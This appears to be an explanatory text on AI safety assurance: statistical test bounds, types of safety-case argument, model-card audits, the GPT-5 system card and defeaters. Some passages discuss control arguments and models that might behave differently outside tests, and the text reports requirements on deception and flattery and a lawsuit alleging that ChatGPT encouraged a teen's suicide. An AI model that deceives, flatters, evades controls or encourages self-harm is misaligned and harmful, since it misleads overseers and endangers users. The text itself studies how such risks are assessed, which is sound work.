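A filter that often missed threats would almost certainly have missed at least one of the 3,000 in the test, so the test rules out high miss rates. A short calculation shows which rates it rules out.

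Suppose the filter misses a proportion p of all threats. It catches any one threat with probability 1 − p, and n independent threats in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a run without a miss would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3,000, this gives 0.0998%, just under 1 in 1,000. The claim requires at least 2,995 tests, so 3,000 is barely enough.

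There is a shortcut that needs no calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when p is small the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Taking logarithms of both sides of the first equation therefore gives np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

and 3 divided by 3,000 is 0.1%.

The 95% describes the reliability of the test. A filter that misses more than 1 in 1,000 threats would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. The chance that this particular filter is good enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the company knew about the filter before testing.

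Now suppose the filter had missed one threat. The chance of at most one miss in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

and this equals 0.05 when p is about 0.16%. The filter's observed miss rate would be only 1 in 3,000, well inside the limit, but the test could no longer rule out a true rate above 1 in 1,000. The single miss would be a defeater for the claim. The company could weaken the claim to 1.6 in 1,000 and check whether the moderators could cope. It could also have the developers improve the filter and test it on 3,000 new threats.

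One miss in about 4,740 tests would bring the bound back to 0.1%, but only if the company had chosen that number in advance. Suppose instead that it stops at 3,000 tests if there are no misses and continues to 4,740 if there is one. A filter with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, and will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Readers should therefore ask when the developers decided how many tests to run.

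The test can also fail good filters. A filter that misses 1 in 2,000 threats, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a miss. A developer who expects a few misses should plan a larger test from the start.

Even a sound claim can leave a serious problem unsolved. If players send 200,000 threats a year, a filter that misses 1 in 1,000 will let 200 through, or almost four a week. The case would still be correct, because the company never claimed to stop every threat, but the moderators would have to be ready for those 200. To show with the same confidence that no more than about 20 a year would get through, the developers would need about 30,000 tests without a miss.

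#### The two assumptions

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning the result of one gives no information about the next. Suppose the developers had collected 300 threats and reworded each nine times to reach 3,000. If the filter gives the same result for all ten versions of a threat, they have effectively run only 300 tests. The upper bound is then about 1%, which would allow 2,000 missed threats a year.

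The calculation also assumes that the test threats resemble the ones players send. If the developers found their examples by searching the chat for violent words, they would have missed threats in slang or with deliberate misspellings. Suppose 10% of real threats are disguised like this and the filter misses 5% of those. It would miss at least 0.5% of all threats, or 1,000 a year, even if it had a perfect score on the test. A larger test built from the same search wouldn't reveal the problem.

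In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to replace this assumption with evidence. They argue that a system's reliability depends on how people use it, so an assessor has to estimate its "operational profile", or how often each kind of input occurs in real use. They also want evidence of robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the model's answer. Their method combines the two to estimate the probability that a model misclassifies a random input. They tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

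The games company could do something similar on a smaller scale. It could have people read a random sample of all chat messages, count how many of the threats are disguised, and test the filter on a set of threats with the same proportion disguised. It could also alter the spelling of each test threat. The assumption would then become a claim supported by evidence, though the company would have to repeat the work as players changed their habits.

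### Types of argument for advanced AI

The filter does one job in one place, but a general-purpose model may write code, answer medical questions and advise on chemistry, and its developer can't list all the settings in which customers will use it. Many researchers have therefore written arguments about what a model can do, whatever the setting. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) call this "upstream" safety, in contrast to the "downstream" safety of a system with a known purpose.

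Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out four types of argument that an advanced AI system will not cause a catastrophe:

- Inability: the system can't cause one, even if people try to make it do so.
- Control: the system might be capable of it, but measures around the system prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one despite such measures, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
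- Deference: credible AI advisors judge that the system is safe.

The types of argument are ordered by how dangerous the model's capabilities are. A developer with a weak model can argue from inability, meaning that the model can't do serious harm, but needs one of the other types once the model becomes capable enough to do so.

An inability claim is the simplest to state but hard to prove by testing. The calculation for the filter worked because the developers sampled ordinary use. Someone who wants help with a weapon will try many approaches and needs only one to work, so 3,000 failures on randomly sampled requests would be weak evidence of inability. The testers have to try at least as hard as a real attacker would, and consider whether someone could make the model more dangerous by training it further. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues,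 2026) accordingly gives an example of a very strong inability claim, which covers the system "regardless of how it is modified or used".

An argument from control can hold even if the model is dangerous, but it depends on other claims. In Lee and colleagues' example, the developer must also show that nobody will modify the system to get around the restrictions and that nobody will steal the model.

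Trustworthiness is difficult to show for another reason. The developer needs to know how the model will behave in situations it has never met, including ones where it could do great damage. Good behaviour in tests is evidence of this only if the model would behave the same way in those situations. The filter's case relies on the same substitution step, but a mistake here could do far more harm.

An argument that defers to an advisor needs evidence that the advisor is competent and honest. If the only such evidence were the word of the system under review, the argument would be circular, which GSN's rule against loops forbids.

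Habli and colleagues redrew the four types of argument as a GSN template. The top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. Each capability gets its own branch, where the case's author argues either that the capability can't lead to such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Trustworthy behaviour and AI advisors both count as controls. The author also has to define "unacceptable outcomes" and "credible AI advisor". This format makes gaps easier to see, but it is still a template. In 2025, Habli and colleagues wrote that such arguments had yet to face independent scrutiny, although companies, most notably Anthropic, had begun to publish preliminary safety cases.

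### Buhl and colleagues' proposals

The four types concern catastrophe, but a developer may want to argue about risk more generally. Buhl and colleagues add a type that Lee and colleagues call "directly risk-based", in which the developer estimates how likely and how serious the harms are and argues that the total risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues also want a case to cover the technology, the organisation and the wider society. For example, a developer that relies on staff to shut down a misbehaving model would need to argue that its staff would notice and act in time.

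Risk-based arguments address the question that a regulator or board has to answer, but their risk estimates may be based on little evidence. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system with a risk score of 0.18, below its owner's limit of 0.25. A reader can't judge that argument without knowing what a score of 0.18 means, how uncertain it is and why the limit is 0.25.

Another form of argument avoids estimating the risk of the particular system. The developer claims that the system complies with the company's safety framework, and that no system that complies with the framework poses an unacceptable risk. If both claims are true, the system's risk is acceptable. Compliance is comparatively easy to check, so nearly all the doubt is about the second claim. If the framework is weak, compliance is little evidence that the system is safe.

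Lee and colleagues describe Buhl and colleagues' paper as mainly high-level guidance, without explicit practical instructions. The paper explains what a case for a frontier model should contain and why one would be useful, but it doesn't present a case for a particular system.

### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues at York object that arguments about capability alone leave out most of what safety engineers do. They combine four arguments in one structure called BIG, which stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded".

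The top argument is about ethics, and its author has to show that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. One of the smaller claims is that no group bears the risks without sharing in the benefits. This claim would cover the filter's unequal treatment of dialects, which the case about threats leaves out.

The level below this is an argument about the whole system in its setting, including the people who use it. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that detects wildfires. Its engineers began with two hazards: the emergency services might miss a fire or go to one that doesn't exist. For the first, they required the service to detect 95% of the active fires in its images, place each fire within 200 metres of its true location and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting.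 For the second, they allowed no more false alarms than an existing service, which averaged 52 a month.

The remaining two arguments are about models, one for those with a specific purpose and one for those with a general purpose. The clearest example of how they link to the system is a model that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. In 2,160 comparisons of consecutive doses, clinicians made large changes in 3% of cases, but the model recommended them in 35%. The researchers added a penalty for large changes to the training objective and gave the model information about the relative change in dose. After retraining, the model's rate fell to 8%.

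The researchers could link this improvement to both a danger to patients and a specific change in the training, which a general accuracy score would not have allowed. But the new rate was still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and agreeing with clinicians more often doesn't prove that patients do better. The system argument would have to address both points.

These examples show parts of the BIG argument applied to different systems. Habli and colleagues did not present a case for one system with every level filled in, and they ended by calling for case studies on actual AI systems. The structure's breadth also makes a case a lot of work to produce. The developer of a general-purpose model may have the evidence for the bottom level, while a hospital or games company has the knowledge for the upper ones, so they would have to write the case together.

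### Reusable templates and a pilot in government

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues, most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published a set of templates for teams with little experience of safety cases. They first reviewed 112 studies from before September 2025 and found that authors often claimed a system was no worse than another without saying whether the other was safe, or how much worse would be too much. Many also did not say how recent, independent or repeatable their evidence was. At most 10% of the studies connected claims to monitoring after release.

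The templates are meant to prevent these omissions. An author who compares two systems must name the comparison and set a limit, state the quality standards for the evidence, and list the changes that would require a new check. Lee and colleagues provide four patterns, which authors can combine:

- For a system whose risks emerge during testing, the author explains each problem, shows that the fix works and keeps searching for more.
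- If nobody knows the right answers, the author argues that the system is no less safe than the existing arrangement.
- When a developer keeps updating a system, the author shows that each version is no less safe than the last.
- Where a regulator or company has set several limits, the author shows that the system meets them and explains which take priority.

Some of Lee and colleagues' short examples are less rigorous than their own rules require. In one, the argument is that a new language model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as two earlier versions that people used safely for over a year. But the new model might have abilities that the earlier versions lacked and the benchmarks don't cover.

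Lee and colleagues also tried the second pattern on a pilot system for assessing bids for government contracts. Two human reviewers normally score each bid, and the pilot replaced one of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bids have no official correct score, so they claimed only that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. They compared the two processes on 200 synthetic bids. The inconsistency rate was 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8% for the human-AI pairs, against a limit of 5%.

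Of the four proposals, this comes closest to a case for a real system, and it shows that a team can fill in the template. The conclusion that the AI "can be safely adopted" goes further than the evidence supports. If the rates count bids, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid in 200, so the results can't show that the new process is better. A 5% limit would also have allowed the new process to be considerably less consistent than the old one.

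More importantly, both numbers in the argument measure consistency, but the claim also covers safety and fairness. Two reviewers can agree on a score that is unfair to a small supplier. The argument also needs a substitution step from synthetic bids to those a government receives, and the team would have to test the system on real bids to support that step.

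## Checking a published card for gaps

A reader can check a published card in two ways. The first is to go through a list of expected items, such as intended uses and results by group, and note which are missing. The second is to pick a claim and ask whether the evidence supports it. If the message filter's card had no results for the second dialect, the first check would reveal the gap. If the developers had tested the filter only on a forum but claimed that it worked in any English-language chat, a reader would need the second check to notice.

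A program can do a rough version of the first check, so researchers have run it on tens of thousands of cards. The second check can take experts many hours per card, and it has been done far less often.

### Missing sections on Hugging Face

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as it stood on 1 October 2022. Of its 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

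Liang and colleagues used an automated keyword search to work out which sections of each card its author had filled in. For example, a mention of CO2 counted as a section on environmental impact.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

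Most developers described how they had trained the model, but more than four in five left out the test results and the limitations, which a buyer needs more than the training details. The most popular models had better cards, but fewer than half of those cards had an evaluation section. The share of cards with a training section was growing by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling.

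A filled-in section could still contain very little. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 were standard text that model-building tools had added automatically. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses covered unsuitable uses, which Mitchell and colleagues had wanted every card to name. Test results were usually for a whole dataset, with no breakdown by group. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production". A warning like this doesn't identify what might go wrong.

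Later studies have updated some of these findings. *Ethical documentation of open-source AI models* (García-Barceló, Tomás and Mazón, 2026), which Khuu and colleagues cite, combines a literature review with another large-scale analysis of cards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a card, about 1.25 million cards. Half were about 238 words or shorter, and the shortest had 11 characters.

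Other results depend heavily on which cards the researchers chose. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards for a wide range of models and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them. In the earlier study, Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in 15% of cards, but they counted every card on the site, including those for models that hardly anyone used, and relied on keywords. Even in the smaller sample, only about 60% of cards covered out-of-scope uses, and about 20% included anything on interpreting the model's workings.

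*Learning From the Best* (2026) includes a close reading of 18 popular cards. Seventeen had sample code to help people run the model, but only 12 had explicit material on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse, which would help someone decide whether to use the model at all.

Automated checks can also report a gap that isn't there. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) covers nearly 98,000 models. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable record of a model's components and properties. The licence field was complete for 73% of models, datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17%, safety risk assessment for 10% and intended use for 0%. It is unlikely that no developer had described intended use, since most of the 18 popular cards covered that or a related subject. The software probably couldn't extract the information from ordinary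 text. A person should look at the card before concluding that its author left something out.

Gaps also tend to occur together. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, analysed 7,902 Hugging Face projects and found a strong association between evaluating a model and documenting its risks. If a card has no test results, its reader has reason to suspect that nobody looked into the risks either.

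### An experiment with adding cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes what people do. They selected 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words, and each took about 40 minutes to write.

The team added 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. The effect of the cards is then

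effect = change for models with new cards − change for the other models

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general rise in traffic.

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the others, so the new cards had almost no effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% for the models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and did not change significantly for the others.

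Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't easily explain why the results differed. The samples were small, and the safest conclusion is that a new card may increase downloads.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of a card's value, because a useful card can persuade someone not to download a model. For example, the games company might read that a filter was unsuitable for automatic blocking and choose another one.

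### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The cards on Hugging Face come from thousands of developers, many of them individuals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applies the first check to large AI companies, and to everything they publish about a model instead of the card alone. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, of which 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards.

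The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their leading model as of May 2025, and seven did. They compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average. An outsider who reads a company's documents without the company's help will probably miss some of what is there.

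The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The table shows, for some of the items, how many companies published enough to earn a point.

| Item | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
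| List of risks considered | 9 |
| List of safeguards trained into the model | 8 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
| Tests of whether the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Sources of licensed training data | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

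Companies listed risks and safeguards much more often than they published evidence about them. Any capability score is hard to interpret if the model may have seen the test questions during training, because a high score may show only that it memorized the answers. Twelve companies published capability results, but none gave readers enough information to rule this out.

On average, companies earned only 15% of the available points for describing the size, contents and accessibility of their training data. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from publishing more. Companies also have more reason to publish capability results, which help sell a model, than risk results, which could help someone sue. These pressures don't fully explain the scores, since IBM earned every point on data and computing power.

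Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero in the category for basic model information, which includes size and architecture. Many of these companies publish a model card or technical report, so Wan and colleagues take the scores as evidence that common forms of documentation are inadequate.

The average had been 58 the year before, but the two editions are hard to compare. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and some became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

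Scores also reflect how much work a company put in. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. The index, like the audit-card scores, measures only disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe.

### Tracing the claims in the GPT-5 system card

The second check concerns what the results show. Khuu and colleagues tried it on the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI published in August 2025. They defined a claim as a statement about what the system can or can't do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. In one example, the threat was that the model might leak personal information. OpenAI responded by filtering the training data better and reported an improvement on earlier models.

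Two annotators, one with experience in AI safety and the other in machine learning, looked for claims in the card. They and a third expert, a specialist in safety-critical systems and in defining system requirements, then settled on a final list of 74 claims. The meetings took about 10 hours over three weeks.

The card doesn't list the requirements GPT-5 had to meet, so the annotators inferred them by asking, for each claim, what requirement OpenAI might have been trying to satisfy. The third expert helped them merge similar requirements and clarify the wording, which left 22.

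Some decisions depended on the meaning of a single word. For example, the annotators had to decide whether a test for bias was also evidence about deception. OpenAI defined deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. A model can give a biased answer without misrepresenting either, so the annotators didn't count the bias test towards the requirement on deception.

The table shows the number of claims for half of the 22 requirements. A claim can count towards several.

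| Implied requirement | Claims |
|---|---|
| Little or no chemical or biological capability | 29 |
| Proper safeguards in the model and the system | 14 |
| Less disallowed content | 12 |
| At least as much resistance to jailbreaks as earlier models | 11 |
| Less deception than earlier models | 8 |
| No help with cyberattacks | 6 |
| Less flattery and automatic agreement than earlier models | 5 |
| Fewer false statements than earlier models | 4 |
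| Continuing research on emotional dependency and distress | 3 |
| Support for many languages | 1 |
| Fairness | 1 |

Of the 74 claims, 29 (39%) were about chemical and biological capability. That may be a sensible priority, since a model that helped someone make a chemical or biological weapon could do enormous harm. But a reader more concerned about fairness would find only one claim about it.

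The totals also make the support look broader than it is. Seven of the claims each count towards the same eight requirements, including those on jailbreaks, privacy and violent attacks. If one of those seven were wrong, all eight requirements would have weaker support.

The requirement on emotional dependency shows why a reader has to check more than the number. Khuu and colleagues found no evidence in the card that directly supported it. The requirement also concerns research that OpenAI intended to do, not how GPT-5 should behave, so no test of the model could show that OpenAI had met it. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager can't treat intended research as a safeguard.

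Khuu and colleagues chose this card partly because it was the last one OpenAI published before a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Raine to take his own life. The researchers cite the lawsuit to argue that developers should properly define requirements for such risks, but they do not link the death to any particular gap in the card.

Nine of the 22 requirements involve a comparison with earlier models. GPT-5 could satisfy the requirement on false statements by making slightly fewer than its predecessor, even if it still made too many for a doctor or lawyer to rely on. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in many of the safety arguments they reviewed. A reader can look up the actual rate and decide whether it is low enough for the intended use.

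The requirements on chemical and biological capability, cyberattacks and self-improvement all depend on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a separate policy document. A reader who wants to know why OpenAI considered a result in these areas acceptable has to read the card alongside the framework.

### A diagram of the fairness claim

Khuu and colleagues drew the arguments for two of the requirements as justification diagrams. Thomas Polacsek introduced this type of diagram in 2016, building on Toulmin's model of argument. Each diagram has a conclusion at the top, one or more strategies that support it, and the evidence for each strategy at the bottom.

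The diagram for fairness takes three steps to draw:

1. Write the requirement as a conclusion: "GPT-5 is fair".
2. Find out how OpenAI tried to establish this, and add it as a strategy: "Benchmarking model biases".
3. Look for the evidence that the strategy produced, and add it at the bottom: "BBQ benchmark result".

BBQ is a set of questions for detecting social biases in a model's answers. OpenAI gave the results for this benchmark, so the diagram has no empty places. If OpenAI had only named the benchmark, the strategy would have had no support and the conclusion would have failed.

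A reader can find the weaknesses by questioning each link. The lower link depends on whether BBQ is a good measure of GPT-5's biases. Khuu and colleagues cite Korean researchers who found that the benchmark needed new questions to cover biases specific to Korean society. A model could therefore do well on the original questions and still repeat prejudices that they don't cover.

The upper link is even weaker because OpenAI didn't define fairness in the card or specify which aspects of it mattered. A model might show no bias on BBQ but give worse medical advice in one language than in another, and readers couldn't tell from the card whether that would make it unfair. OpenAI also didn't explain why the BBQ results were good enough.

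The same kind of diagram for the message filter could have "The filter treats speakers of both dialects equally" as its conclusion. The strategy would be to compare how often the filter wrongly blocks each group's messages, and the evidence would be the rates of 2% and 20%. As with GSN, a diagram can be complete and still have a false conclusion. This one would also have no empty places, but its evidence contradicts its conclusion.

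### The chemical and biological branches

OpenAI covered chemical and biological capabilities in one section of the card. Khuu and colleagues gave each its own branch in their second diagram and found considerably more support for the biological branch.

| | Chemical branch | Biological branch |
|---|---|---|
| Support specific to the branch | One assessment against a threshold | Three strategies, on how much the model could help people with biological work |
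| Support common to both | Effective safeguards | Effective safeguards |

If the safeguards failed, the argument about chemical weapons would rest on a single assessment. The biological argument would still have its three strategies, which vary in quality. One is to evaluate how much the model could help expert users. The diagram's evidence for this is that OpenAI had a specific model for trusted experts, but that doesn't show how much those experts could do with it.

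The safeguards matter to both branches and account for half of the evidence for the whole requirement. A reader with limited time should therefore start with the evidence that the safeguards work, because a serious flaw there would weaken both arguments. Khuu and colleagues' diagram makes this easier to see than the card does, where the same material is spread through a long text.

Both branches also rely on people outside OpenAI, including contractors and the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies. They took part in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave dangerously. OpenAI named several of these organisations, but in the section on one benchmark it mentioned "12 independent PhD experts" without explaining who they were or why it withheld their names. Readers can't judge how independent or well qualified these experts were. The audit card that Staufer and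 colleagues proposed would have included this information.

Much of the test material is also confidential, which makes sense because questions about making weapons could help an attacker. But readers then have to trust the company that built the model. Khuu and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a carmaker under commercial pressure programmed its cars to cheat on environmental tests. They don't accuse OpenAI of cheating. A company can reduce the need for trust by letting outsiders run the confidential tests and publish their own conclusions.

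### Limits of the GPT-5 study

The study covers one card from one company, and Khuu and colleagues state that the results can't be generalised to other cards.

The annotators also had to infer the requirements, and they may have guessed wrong. One of the 22 is that GPT-5 should maximise its ability to improve itself within a defined scope. That is an odd safety requirement, because the Preparedness Framework treats self-improvement as a risk that may call for safeguards. The annotators counted 10 claims towards it. If OpenAI had no such goal, those claims were about something else, such as whether the ability was still below the danger level. Khuu and colleagues suggest asking the people who write system cards, in interviews, whether they recognise the requirements.

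Counting claims doesn't measure how strong they are. One large, well-designed study of fairness could be more convincing than 29 weak claims about weapons. Khuu and colleagues agree that a low count doesn't make a requirement unimportant, and use the counts to show where OpenAI went into detail. They published the list of claims with links to the original passages, so others can check their decisions.

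There is some evidence that the problems aren't unique to GPT-5. Khuu and colleagues had earlier analysed the cards for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemma 3N, and consider the results consistent. They found recurring patterns of argument in the three cards and expressed them as justification diagrams. They also showed that software can use such a diagram to alert developers when the evidence stops supporting a claim. For example, if developers retrained the filter and its false positive rate for one dialect rose above a set limit, the software could mark the fairness claim as unsupported before anyone published the new card.

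### Why a card can pass one check and fail the other

The fairness claim for GPT-5 would pass most versions of the first check, because a reviewer with a list would look for a test of bias and find results on a well-known benchmark. The reviewer would find the problems only by asking what OpenAI meant by "fair" and whether the benchmark measures it.

Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, proposes rating a document and its evidence separately. The reviewer picks a claim and rates the document from 0 to 4 in eight categories, such as the threat, the tests and the safeguards. Each category has a weight, and the weights add up to 100:

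score = sum of (weight × rating ÷ 4)

Safeguards and remaining risk have the largest weight, 18, so a rating of 2 out of 4 there adds 9 points. The reviewer then states how much confidence the evidence deserves. High confidence requires published methods and meaningful checks by outsiders, while confidence is low if the claim depends mainly on secret or unspecified evidence. A company that explains its reasoning clearly in every category but keeps all its results secret could receive a high score with low confidence.

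Samadi also lists six things a reader should be able to identify before assessing a safety claim. Suppose the filter's developers describe the filter in their card as "safe for children's games". The table applies the six to this claim.

| What the reader needs | What the filter's card contains |
|---|---|
| The subject of the claim | The filter, but not which version |
| The setting where the claim holds | Children's games |
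| The threat | Abusive messages, with nothing on who might send them or how they might disguise them |
| The standard for judging the evidence | Nothing |
| The evidence | The filter blocked 94% of abusive messages on a public forum |
| The decision that depends on the result | Nothing |

The card has an intended use, a description of the test data and a result, so a program searching for those sections would find them all. However, the filter is meant for a children's game but was tested on data from a forum. The card also gives no standard for safety, so a reader can't tell whether the developers would still have called the filter safe if it had blocked only 80%.

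A card can also fail the first check and pass the second. Suppose a rival company publishes a card with nothing on training data or environmental impact. The company claims only that its filter blocks at least 90% of abusive messages in one named children's game, and supports this with a large random sample of messages from that game. A reviewer who counted sections would prefer the first card, but the game's operator would have better evidence for choosing the rival's filter.

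## Looking for flaws in an assurance case

An assurance case sets out its claims and the reasons for believing them, so a reviewer can start looking for mistakes straight away, whereas a reader of a model card may first have to work out what the argument is. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) mentions that a typical case for an air traffic control system can have over 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents. Nobody can check all of that equally closely, so reviewers need ways of finding the weak points.

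### Three targets for a defeater

A defeater, or reason for doubt, can target a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Reviewers often begin a defeater with "unless". In an example from *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), the makers of a small drone claim that it can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is "unless there is unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes".

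The claim in the message filter's case is that the filter misses at most 1 in 1,000 threats, and the evidence is that it caught all 3,000 threats in a test. A reviewer could attack the case in any of three places.

| Target | Name | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | Rebutting defeater | Moderators check 5,000 threats that players sent and find that the filter missed 15 | The filter misses about 3 in 1,000, so the claim is almost certainly false |
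| The evidence | Undermining defeater | The developers had used 200 of the test threats to tune the filter | Only 2,800 tests count, and the upper bound rises to 1.07 in 1,000 |
| The step between them | Undercutting defeater | The developers collected the test threats before players knew about the filter, and players now disguise their threats | The test result is correct but reveals little about current threats |

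If the moderators are right, the company has to improve the filter or weaken the claim. The other two defeaters remove the company's reason for believing the claim but don't show that it's false. They also need different repairs. Another few hundred tests would make up for the 200 that don't count, but even 10,000 more tests on old threats wouldn't show how the filter handles disguised ones.

Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because all the evidence is true. A reviewer can look for them by asking what could make the claim false without changing any of the test results.

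A single defeater can also damage several parts of a case. If the test report covers the wrong version of the filter, every claim that depends on the report is in doubt. To estimate roughly how serious the problem is, Gohar and colleagues suggest starting with the claim or evidence that the defeater attacks directly and tracing what else depends on it.

### Eliminative argumentation

Authors usually build a case by collecting reasons to believe the main claim. In the early 2010s John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed eliminative argumentation, in which the author lists reasons why a claim might be false and tries to rule them out one at a time. Confidence in the claim increases as fewer of these reasons remain.

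For the filter, the company might begin with four doubts:

- The filter misses disguised threats.
- The developers tested a different version from the one in use.
- When the chat is busy, some messages skip the filter.
- The people who labelled the test messages overlooked some threats.

The company can deal with the doubt about versions by comparing the version number in the test report with the one on its servers. But someone might have changed the filter's settings without changing the number, so the company has to check the settings too. The company continues until the remaining doubts are too small to matter or it cannot remove them.

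Suppose it rules out everything except the disguised threats. Goodenough and colleagues would record this as three doubts eliminated out of four, which is not the same as a 75% chance that the claim is true, because the remaining doubt could be the one that matters most. The count also depends on how the author divides the doubts. If the company has ten servers and lists the version on each as a separate doubt, it can report 12 out of 13 without learning anything new.

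The method forces authors to consider failure, but they can rule out only the doubts they think of. That is a good reason to have other people, especially moderators and players, add to the list.

### Defeater Cards

A list of doubts is of limited use to a later reviewer who can't tell where they came from or why someone dismissed them. Gohar and colleagues, at Iowa State University, reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and related subjects and concluded that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out the reasoning. They drew up 16 criteria for better records and turned them into a form, inspired partly by model cards. Each card has a version, a date and a status, such as "open" or "mitigated", and answers six questions:

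- What is the doubt, which part of the case does it affect, and how did anyone find it?
- Why does it matter, and what does it assume?
- Who raised it, and what expertise or software did they use?
- When does the problem occur?
- Where in the system does it occur, and under what conditions?
- How are the developers dealing with it, how well does the remedy work, and what risk remains?

One of their two main examples concerns a drone that flies out of its operator's sight and has to detect other aircraft by combining signals from radar, a camera and a receiver for their broadcasts. The safety case was based on the assumption that combining three sensors would make detection more reliable. In flight tests the sensors sometimes disagreed, and the drone switched back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The card includes an explanation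 that a diagram would probably lack: combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors.

The card also helps readers check whether a remedy fits the problem. The developers' remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This should help with glare, but radar clutter can also cause the disagreement, and the remedy doesn't work on every type of drone. Appropriately, the card is still marked "open" and includes a warning that the drone may miss other aircraft.

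People can use the form dishonestly. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts and resolves them to make a case look strong, while leaving out the serious ones. They also noticed that some published defeaters amount to little more than "unless it doesn't work". They have filled in cards for several kinds of system but haven't yet tested whether reviewers who use the cards find more mistakes.

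### Suggestions from language models

Language models can produce a long list of possible defeaters in seconds. *CoDefeater*, a 2024 study by four of the same researchers, tested this on safety cases for two systems. The models found doubts that experts had identified and some plausible new ones. That makes them useful for brainstorming, but it is hard to know from two systems what share of the serious doubts they would find in an unfamiliar case. An engineer also has to read every suggestion and discard the irrelevant ones.

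Chen and colleagues used language models to draft assurance cases rather than look for flaws in them. They compared drafts by ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and PaLM 2 with cases written by people, and found them 50% to 80% similar. Similarity is a poor measure of quality, since a perfect copy of a flawed case would score 100%. Their software, Trusta, also translates claims into formulas and checks whether the smaller claims imply the larger one. It found some subtle errors that people usually miss. This kind of check can test whether the claim about the filter follows from its premises, but not whether the test threats resemble real ones.

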